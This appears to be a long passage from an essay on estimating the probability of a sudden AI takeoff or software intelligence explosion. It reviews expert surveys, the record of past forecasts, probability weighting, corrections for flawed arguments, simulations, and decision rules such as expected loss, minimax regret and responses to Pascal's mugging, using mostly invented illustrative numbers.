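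Readers can also misinterpret the answers. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The average expert said 23% for the rapid one. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had presented the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected its wording.

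People who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60%. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, although the surveys were also more than two years apart and worded slightly differently. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 14% agreed. They found ten of the 25 they interviewed through personal contacts and recommendations. Such a sample is useful for collecting arguments but not for estimating how common each opinion is.

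### Company employees and shared evidence

Many of the best-informed people work for AI companies and have seen unpublished results. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. But companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and investors reward bold claims. Academics face their own pressures. One participant said that a researcher who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

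Self-interest doesn't explain everything that company staff say. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic helped write September's warning about an intelligence explosion, which asks for independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work. They also called such an explosion far from certain (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Employees are probably more reliable on what their systems can do now than on how research will respond to automation, because nobody has experience of the latter.

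November's forecasts also support one another less than the same number of independent forecasts would. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their new dates. Patel also cites it, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, another member of the AI Futures Project, for help with his essay. Mowshowitz treats Christiano's forecast as a further reaction to the report and asks why so many people needed it before they believed what the companies were already saying. If the true speedup at Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range, at 1.3 instead of 2, most of these forecasts should shift later together.

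### The record so far

Epoch AI reviewed how well 421 people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly junior, and half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
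| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the first score to about 72% and the fourth to 24%. The forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate, apart from one large underestimate. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, although the starting figure was a few months out of date. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

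Other groups' forecasts were less accurate. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that 33% meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests.

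Forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for general AI moved from 2027 to the end of 2029 during 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It has since moved earlier again. The group now infers from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, but in August 2026 even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

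Long-range forecasts are harder to score because their deadlines have not arrived. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050. After more than a decade of rapid progress, LEAP's central date is still 2050. LEAP's stricter standard could explain why the date is no earlier, but experts may also raise the standard as AI improves.

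### Does an error about speed suggest a jump?

Forecasters can badly underestimate a trend even when it grows smoothly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At a steady four-month doubling time, the horizon would be eight times as long after a year. The old estimate predicts 4.5 times, which would be too low by a factor of nearly two.

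A surprise that arrives in one day can also be small. In April, LEAP experts expected the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was most of the gain expected for the year, but only about one doubling, which takes roughly four months at Kokotajlo's new pace.

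The failure of the AI Futures Project's model is more relevant because it concerned the feedback loop itself. One miss is weak evidence that the model is wrong, since events with a 4% probability sometimes happen. But the miss is still a good reason to allow for a wider range of returns on automated research, and so to give a software intelligence explosion somewhat more weight. It is a much weaker reason to expect a jump off the trend, because the loop can accelerate without one.

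Pessimists about automated research may have more reason to expect a jump than optimists do. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected gradual improvements to be enough, which suggests a continuous takeoff. Several academics thought an important idea was missing. If they are right, progress may be slower for years, but finding that idea could bring a large gain. A survey that asked only for dates would make the academics look less worried.

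Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, but progress that fast could still be continuous. The older figure of 10–20% for Yudkowsky's picture is one of the few probabilities any forecaster has given for something like a jump. No survey of similar size to Grace's has asked AI researchers for such an estimate.

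## From the evidence to a probability

To turn the evidence into a probability, a forecaster has to define one event and use that definition throughout. Suppose the event is that, in some twelve-month period during the takeoff, AI progresses at least as much as it would have in ten years at its earlier pace. Company A and Company B in the opening example would both count, so the event covers both a jump and a fast continuous takeoff. This definition assumes that a takeoff happens, so someone who wants the probability by 2030 also has to account for the chance that the takeoff comes later or never.

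### A weighted average of four views

A forecaster who is unsure which view of intelligence is right can give each view a weight, multiply that weight by the estimated chance of a sudden takeoff if the view is right, and add up the results. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| View of intelligence | Weight | Chance of the event if the view is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general method | 0.15 | 40% | 6.0% |
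| A large collection of tools | 0.35 | 5% | 1.75% |
| A quantity that grows smoothly with computing power | 0.35 | 10% | 3.5% |
| The ability to learn quickly | 0.15 | 15% | 2.25% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 13.5% |

The calculation is valid only if exactly one view holds, but the views overlap. The forecaster should therefore treat each weight as the probability that its view is the best guide to how AI will improve.

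Evidence from history, growth models and surveys mostly affects the chances in the third column. For example, large jumps were rare among past technologies, which is a reason to keep the 5% low. Each piece of evidence should count only once, so a forecaster who lowers the 40% because jumps are rare should not also lower the total for that reason.

If the forecaster rereads Yudkowsky on human evolution and moves 0.15 of the weight from the toolbox view to the one-method view, the total rises from 13.5% to 18.75%, although nobody has run an experiment or released a new model. With the third column fixed, different weights can produce any total between 5% and 40%. The figures in the third column are no more certain than the weights. Halving them all lowers the original total to 6.75%, and doubling them raises it to 27%.

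Data can shift the weights only if the views predict different data. An observation twice as likely under the one-method view as under each of the others would raise that view's weight from 0.15 to 0.26 and the total probability to 17%. Even evidence of that strength is hard to find, since the success of large trained models gives some support to both the one-method view and the toolbox view. The probability therefore depends mostly on beliefs about intelligence that the data barely constrain.

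### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some people would reject these numbers and argue for a far lower probability, such as 0.1%. An argument can lead to 0.1% and still be a poor reason to believe 0.1%, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. The calculation gives the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The forecaster also has to consider the case where it isn't:

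P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument for 0.1% is 90% likely to be sound, and the forecaster would put the probability at 10% without it. The overall probability is then 0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1, or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. The next table shows how the result changes with the argument's chance of being sound and the probability the forecaster would give without it.

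| Chance that the argument is sound | 1% if it is flawed | 10% if it is flawed | 30% if it is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 0.37% | 3.1% | 9.1% |

Ord and colleagues developed the idea for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. In their main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had helped write a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. It is very hard to be that sure of any chain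 of reasoning.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have known about radioactive heating, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculation errors are even more common. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

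Safety arguments have also failed in this way. An American collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years. But people can only find themselves on a planet that survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

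Arguments about AI takeoff are much less secure than arguments about particle physics. The theory is in dispute, the models leave out known bottlenecks, and nobody can check them against past takeoffs. Most of these arguments seem to have at least a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. An argument like this makes it very hard to justify putting the probability of a sudden takeoff at 0.1%, unless the forecaster would also give a very low probability without the argument.

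The correction hardly affects moderate estimates. If the forecaster's 13.5% is 90% likely to rest on sound reasoning, and the probability would be 10% if the reasoning is unsound, the corrected estimate is 13.2%. Very high estimates fall further, with a 99% forecast dropping to about 90% under the same assumptions.

#### Does this inflate every risk?

An obvious objection is that the method might also rule out ever dropping a pencil, because nobody can show with certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that very small probabilities can be reliable, as they must be for anyone to run a lottery.

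The objection is stronger against the 10% that the forecaster falls back on. Anybody can describe a strange future, say that the argument against it has a 10% chance of being wrong, assume the future has a 10% probability if the argument is wrong, and arrive at a 1% risk. But thousands of strange futures are incompatible with one another, so most of them must have probabilities far below 1%. The forecaster therefore needs separate evidence for the probability assumed if the argument is wrong.

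There is some evidence of this kind for a sudden takeoff. Researchers can describe the mechanism, companies are trying to build it, and measured returns on software research are close to the level at which progress would accelerate. This evidence does not establish a probability of 10%, but it makes a few percent far more reasonable than it would be for the pencil. A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm overrides every other concern. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who warn about AI are not claiming tiny probabilities.

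A forecaster can defend a low estimate by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments for 0.1% are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the total probability of a sudden takeoff drops from 1.1% to 0.2%. But arguments for a gradual takeoff are rarely independent. The argument from past technologies and Christiano's point about developers both depend on people continuing to improve AI much as they improve other products. If AI takes over that work, both arguments could fail.

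### What a percentage from a simulation means

A simulation still depends on these judgments. The computer draws the inputs at random and counts the results, but somebody has to choose the ranges from which it draws. Li and colleagues, for example, take a published range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the returns ratio, r. They turn the range into a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and find that 74% of it lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Similar calculations with two other ranges from the earlier table of estimates give very different results.

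| Source of the range | Share of draws with r above 1 |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 13% |
| Image recognition | 74% |
| Language models | 97% |

A forecaster could report any of these as the output of a simulation. Li and colleagues warn that checking such a calculation does not support its input range.

Models also leave out mechanisms. The earlier correction for experiments removes two-thirds of the measured returns, which would cut the share for language models from 97% to about 7%. The 49% in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* comes from a model with no such correction.

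Forethought simulated an event close to the one in this example. It estimated a roughly 20% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone will compress more than ten years of AI progress into less than one. The estimate depends on how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and the range for that input came partly from knowledgeable people's guesses. Raising the top of the range from a factor of 10^10 to a factor of 10^16 added roughly ten percentage points to the estimate. The 20% is a reasonable summary of what Forethought's researchers believed, but drawing thousands of random numbers added no evidence for those beliefs.

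Simulations are more reliable for comparisons. Tadepalli found that efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in 80% of draws and considers this a more robust result than the 49%.

### One number, a range or no number

When the evidence is this weak, some forecasters give a single probability, some give a range, and others decline to give either.

A single number is easy to compare with other people's forecasts and with the cost of a precaution. It also exposes inconsistencies, such as giving a higher probability to an explosion by 2028 than to one by 2030. If a forecaster gives single numbers for many questions, other people can later check how often the events given a 20% chance happened.

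But a single number doesn't show how well supported it is. Someone who has thrown a weighted die thousands of times might put the chance of a six at 13.5%, and a few more throws would hardly change that estimate. The forecaster with four views of intelligence reached the same figure and abandoned it after rereading one argument. Readers who see only "13.5%" can't tell these cases apart, and the decimal place makes the weaker estimate look like a measurement. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also saying how easily their estimate would change.

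A forecaster can show the uncertainty by giving a range. Philosophers call this imprecise probability, and it represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities instead of one. For example, a forecaster might accept any weight from 0.05 to 0.30 for the one-method view and give the remaining weight to the toolbox view. The probability of the event is then between 10% and 18.75%. If the chances in the third column could also be half or double the original figures, the range widens to 5–37.5%.

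The best objection to a range is that its ends are as arbitrary as a single number. A forecaster who cannot defend 15% cannot defend 5% or 30% either, and now has two numbers to justify. Anyone who keeps widening the range to be safe will end up near 0–100%, which is useless. A range also doesn't settle what to do when 5% would favor one action and 37.5% another, so anyone using it to make decisions needs an additional rule.

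Sarma and colleagues recommend putting much less effort into estimating precise probabilities. They point out that defense planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to plan for AI in the same way, preparing for futures that are plausible, serious and currently neglected. They add that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that probability.

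This is good advice for planners who already have a short list of futures, but someone has to decide which futures to include. A government that plans for a sudden AI takeoff and not for an alien invasion has judged the takeoff to be more likely, even if it never wrote down a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Planners who refuse to estimate a risk still have to choose how to respond to it, even if they choose to do nothing.

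A range seems best for a public statement about sudden takeoff, provided that the forecaster also publishes the weights and probabilities behind it. Readers who reject an assumption can then change it and work out their own answer. A single number is useful for scoring forecasts for accuracy, and it does little harm if nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

### What could narrow the range

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes looking at the returns on software research, how much that research depends on expensive experiments, and how soon the returns diminish. The quickest sign of high returns would be that the efficiency of leading companies' AI algorithms was doubling faster and faster. But the cause would be unclear, because the companies may also be running more experiments on more chips.

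METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic has the same weakness. Controlled experiments like those Ho and Whitfill proposed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* could separate the causes.

#### Why good measurements may not settle it

Ord shows that returns measured over a finite stretch of progress, however accurately, can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster assumes a particular form for the equation. Suppose a company measures a returns ratio of 1.3 over six doublings of efficiency. Progress will keep accelerating if the ratio stays at 1.3 but slow down if it falls to 0.8 after the seventh doubling, and the six measurements fit both outcomes. Likewise, a measured ratio of 0.9 could later rise above 1.

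Jones's equation avoids the problem by assuming that the ratio never changes, though no one has observed this. Ord still counts a measured ratio above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and a ratio below 1 as limited evidence against one. He also suggests checking whether the ratio has been rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink.

His result concerns growth that continues to infinity. The event in this example needs only ten years of progress, which requires less extrapolation but still an enormous amount. In the worked example from the growth models, software efficiency originally doubled every 4.5 months. Ten years at that pace is about 27 doublings, or a hundred-millionfold improvement. Counting the past contribution of better and more numerous chips would raise the requirement further. If software could improve only a millionfold, or about twenty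 doublings, before reaching its limit, an intelligence explosion could reach that limit and still fall short of ten years' progress.

#### How many improvements an observer would need

The start of an explosion may also be hard to recognize. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random intervals, whose average length stays constant if growth is steady and shrinks if it is accelerating. The observer makes a single decision and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses the λ and β of the worked example, and its last two columns assume that growth is accelerating.

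| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months before the decision | Average months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Large improvements give much less warning than small ones. An observer needs fewer of them to see a pattern, but each takes so long to arrive that most of the available time has passed by then. When improvements are small, each interval is only slightly shorter than the last on average, but the differences add up, so the strength of the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements.

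Unlike any government, this observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Someone who did not know the original pace might need about 60% more improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect with that many. However, real observers can use evidence that the model leaves out, such as interviews with researchers and records of who does the work.

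Waiting for statistical proof could leave too little time to respond. If each improvement doubles efficiency and a response takes twelve months, the response has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. The worked example begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so even a government that started on the first day would be too late 14% of the time.

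#### Why the date stays so open

A forecaster who knew that r was above 1, but not by how much, could not predict when an explosion would happen. In the growth model, halving the gap between λ and β doubles the wait. If r is just above 1, an explosion is certain in the model but could be decades away.

Li and colleagues work this out using the published range of 0.73 to 2.09. Among the values above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Each time the length of the wait doubles, the chance of exceeding it roughly halves. This chance falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though every one of these cases ends in an explosion.

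Most of the very long waits come from not knowing r, rather than from bad luck in the timing of discoveries. If r is known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubles efficiency, 95% of explosions happen within 32 months. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development, but they show why a forecaster could believe that an explosion is likely and still have very little idea when it will happen.

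### Separate estimates for a jump and an explosion

The 13.5% covers two ways AI could make ten years of progress in one year. A single advance might make it jump above its trend, or a software intelligence explosion might take it through all the intermediate levels. The next table divides the invented chances between them.

| View of intelligence | Weight | Chance of a jump | Chance of a sufficiently fast explosion |
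|---|---|---|---|
| One general method | 0.15 | 25% | 15% |
| A large collection of tools | 0.35 | 1% | 4% |
| A quantity that grows smoothly with computing power | 0.35 | 1% | 9% |
| The ability to learn quickly | 0.15 | 8% | 7% |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 5.65% | 7.85% |

The two totals depend on different evidence. If experiments showed that r was far below 1 and unlikely to rise, the 7.85% chance of an explosion would shrink towards zero, but the 5.65% chance of a jump would hardly change. Moving 0.15 of the weight from the toolbox view to the one-method view raises the chance of a jump by 3.6 percentage points and the chance of an explosion by 1.65.

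Most of the evidence counts against a jump, including the history of technology and the modest size of the jumps in AI so far. The main reasons to keep the probability above a few percent are the example of human evolution and the possibility that an important idea is still missing.

The evidence on a software intelligence explosion is much more balanced. Most central estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 1.3, close enough to the threshold that a modest error would reverse the conclusion. Even if an explosion began, it might not compress ten years of progress into one. Forethought gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year after full automation, and about a 20% chance for ten years.

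## How to decide when the probability is not known

A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution may only need to know whether the probability of a sudden takeoff is above some threshold, not its exact value. The threshold depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### One precaution at three prices

Suppose a sudden takeoff would cause a loss of 100 units in an unprepared country, and a precaution would halve that loss. The government has to buy the precaution before anyone knows whether a takeoff is coming. The table shows the country's total loss if the precaution costs 1, 10 or 30 units. The numbers are invented.

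| Choice | Loss without a sudden takeoff | Loss with one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Buy the precaution for 1 | 1 | 51 |
| Buy the precaution for 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Buy the precaution for 30 | 30 | 80 |

The most familiar rule is to minimize the expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the probability of a sudden takeoff is 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100, or 10. Buying the precaution for 1 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 51, or 6. The precaution saves 50 if the takeoff happens, so it is worth buying when the probability is above its price divided by 50. For prices of 1, 10 and 30, the thresholds are 2%, 20% and 60%.

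Now suppose the government's advisers agree only that the probability is between 1% and 20%. The next table shows whether the government would buy the precaution under each of the main decision rules.

| What the government minimizes | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, at a probability of 1% | No | No | No |
| Expected loss, at 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Expected loss, at 20% | Yes | Tie | No |
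| Expected loss, at the worst probability in the range | Yes | Tie | No |
| Largest possible regret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest possible loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the precaution costs 1, only someone who puts the probability below 2% would refuse it. Buying it when the probability is 1% raises the expected loss by only 0.5, whereas not buying it when the probability is 20% raises the expected loss by 9. If it costs 30, only someone guarding against the largest possible loss would buy it, so the serious disagreement is about the middle price.

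### The case for and against each rule

Expected value has the strongest theoretical support. Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency standards acts as if they had a probability for every outcome and chose the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the person values an outcome. But people can meet those standards with almost any probability. In this example, an adviser who puts the probability at 1% and one who puts it at 10% are both consistent, yet they disagree about the cheapest precaution.

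Many people also break Savage's standards when they don't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the second. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single probability can explain this, because if they think red is less than 50% likely in the second urn, they should think black is more than 50% likely there and prefer that urn when black wins.

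In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows for such choices. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected loss under the probability that is worst for that option, and picks the option with the lowest such loss. With a range of 1% to 20%, the worst-case expected loss is 20 for doing nothing and 11, 20 or 40 for the precaution, depending on its price.

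This rule uses what the advisers agree on, but in this example the answer depends entirely on the top of the range. If one adviser admits that 40% is possible, even without having learned anything new, doing nothing scores 40 and the precaution at the middle price scores 30, so the government buys the precaution. People who are candid about how little they know will therefore spend more on precautions than overconfident people. That may sometimes be right, but admitting ignorance is an odd reason to spend more.

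In 1951, Savage suggested a rule that needs no probabilities. A government following it picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. At the middle price of 10, doing nothing risks a regret of 40, because the government could lose 100 instead of 60, while buying risks a regret of only 10. At the highest price of 30, doing nothing risks a regret of 20 and buying risks 30. Under this rule, the government therefore buys at 10 and refuses at 30.

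The rule helps people avoid glaring mistakes, but in a choice between two options with two possible outcomes, it always gives the same answer as treating the outcomes as equally likely. A government that used it for such a choice would act as if the chance of a sudden takeoff were 50%, even if none of its advisers put the chance above 20%.

An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the government could subsidize faster AI development, which would gain 40 without a sudden takeoff and lose 160 with one. The largest regret from buying the precaution at the middle price rises from 10 to 50, because the government would miss the gain if there were no sudden takeoff. The largest regret is 40 for doing nothing and 100 for the subsidy, so the government now does nothing, even though the subsidy does not make the precaution less useful.

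Savage also described a version for groups whose members disagree, which avoids the first problem. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how big a mistake each option would be, and the group picks the option whose biggest mistake, across all members, is smallest. If the precaution costs 1, an adviser who puts the probability at 1% thinks buying it is a mistake of 0.5, and an adviser who puts it at 20% thinks refusing is a mistake of 9, so the group buys. If it costs 10, the second adviser is indifferent and the first thinks buying is a mistake of 9.5, so the group refuses. This version seems a better guide for a divided government than the original rule.

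The statistician Abraham Wald studied the most cautious rule, which is to minimize the largest possible loss. Under this rule, the government would pay anything up to 50 for the precaution, even if the chance of a sudden takeoff were one in a billion. The rule is hard to defend unless the cost of the precaution is easy to bear and the country could never recover from the loss.

The precautionary principle has a mild and a strong form. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international environmental agreement, uses a mild form. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it does not accept "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This supports the cheapest precaution but doesn't settle whether to take the other two, because people first have to agree on what is cost-effective. Under the strong form, nobody may go ahead with a technology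 until they have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own, so the strong form would forbid them too. For example, delaying AI research might delay a cure for a disease, and nobody could show that the delay was safe.

### When a tiny probability outweighs everything else

The thresholds in the example depend on the size of the loss. If a sudden takeoff could cause a loss of a trillion units instead of 100, the most expensive precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 60 in a trillion. People who think extinction would destroy the value of an enormous future work with numbers like these, and critics worry that the largest imaginable loss would then determine every decision.

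*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the worry with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one. Because he is committed to maximizing expected value, he hands over the wallet.

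Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it roughly as the claim that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning it better than the certain benefit. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

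One approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that people could neglect anything less likely than about 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed a cutoff nearer 1 in 2 quadrillion. With any cutoff, people may ignore repeated small risks that together exceed it. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million will ignore a daily risk of one in two million, although it adds up to about half a percent over thirty years.

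Another approach is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, so that beyond some point extra lives barely change its value.

Wilkinson thinks both ways of avoiding fanaticism have worse consequences than accepting it. In his first argument, a 99% chance of saving a vast number of people seems better than saving one person for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. After a thousand steps that each cut the probability by 1%, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and the steps can go on forever. Anyone who rejects the resulting gamble has to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements makes the outcome better overall.

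The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains a second argument. People who reject fanaticism, but whose choices don't depend on the overall scale of the stakes, must sometimes prefer a tiny benefit to a vast one because the tiny one is very slightly more likely. They would need to know some probabilities with unlimited precision, and nobody knows even the first digit of the probability of a sudden takeoff.

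Wilkinson's other arguments concern distant events that the decision can't affect. If there is a limit on total value, the worth of saving a million people depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone might also refuse a gamble until they learned about the distant past, even though they knew they would accept it whatever they learned. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principle behind this last argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can't rely on it without restricting it.

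The dispute remains open, but Wilkinson gives a practical reason to distrust the feeling that a risk is too small to matter. People often feel this way about risks of 1%. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

### Is a sudden takeoff a Pascal's mugging?

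The bottom of the advisers' range, 1%, is 100 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. People who take the risk seriously often cite such figures, but Thornley (2026), in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, thinks they should instead use the probability that an action makes a difference. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth and a stranger offered to stop it by magic for $10, the certainty of disaster would not make the offer any better.

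A government's chance of making a difference could be quite large. If the probability of a catastrophe from a sudden takeoff is between 1% and 20%, a precaution that would halve it lowers it by 0.5 to 10 percentage points. An individual's chance is much smaller. If 10,000 people together lower the probability by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of one in a million.

People accept odds like that in other parts of life. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of building safety, where a building may collapse less than once in a million years of use. One careless inspection will almost certainly do no harm, but nobody thinks it foolish to inspect thoroughly. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* makes the same comparison with voting and political campaigning. Thornley adds that individuals may have better odds in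 AI than these examples suggest, because the field is changing quickly and relatively few executives and officials make the important decisions.

Some appeals to the future of humanity are Pascal's muggings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will change the course of history. The person asked has no particular reason to think that buying the pint would help more than refusing. An inspector, by contrast, knows how a cracked beam leads to a collapse.

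One useful check is to leave the distant future out of the calculation and see whether a precaution is still worthwhile. Suppose the probability of a sudden takeoff is 1%, and it would kill 1% of the people alive today, or about 80 million. Halving the probability would save 400,000 lives on average, which would justify a large budget under almost any view of small probabilities. The debate about fanaticism matters for proposals that fail this check, such as giving up most of the world's income to lower the risk by one in a billion, but it is no reason to reject reporting rules or emergency plans.

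### Should sudden scenarios get extra weight?

Some people argue that work on AI risk should concentrate on sudden scenarios, even if they are unlikely, because nobody will have time to correct mistakes. In a slow takeoff, later researchers will know more, see the problems coming and probably fix many of them, so work done today is more likely to be redundant. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related argument for prioritizing risks that might arrive early, because more people will be available to work on the later ones.

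A fair comparison must also include how likely today's work is to succeed in each scenario. In this invented example, the last row is the product of the other three.

| | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that nobody fixes the problem later | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that work done now would fix it | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the work makes the difference | 0.5% | 1.8% |

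The first two rows alone give 10% for the sudden scenario and 9% for the gradual one, so the argument for extra weight offsets a ninefold difference in probability. Including the third row reverses the conclusion. Preparation may well be less effective in a sudden takeoff, because researchers can't first test their methods on moderately powerful systems, and methods designed for today's models may not work on a very different design.

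The second row may also be too optimistic about gradual scenarios. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and hard-to-reverse decisions to follow one another quickly. They argue that people can't leave all these decisions to more advanced AI, because some will arise before it exists and some opportunities to act will close early. If the chance that nobody fixes the problem later is 30% instead of 10%, the gradual scenario's figure triples to 5.4%.

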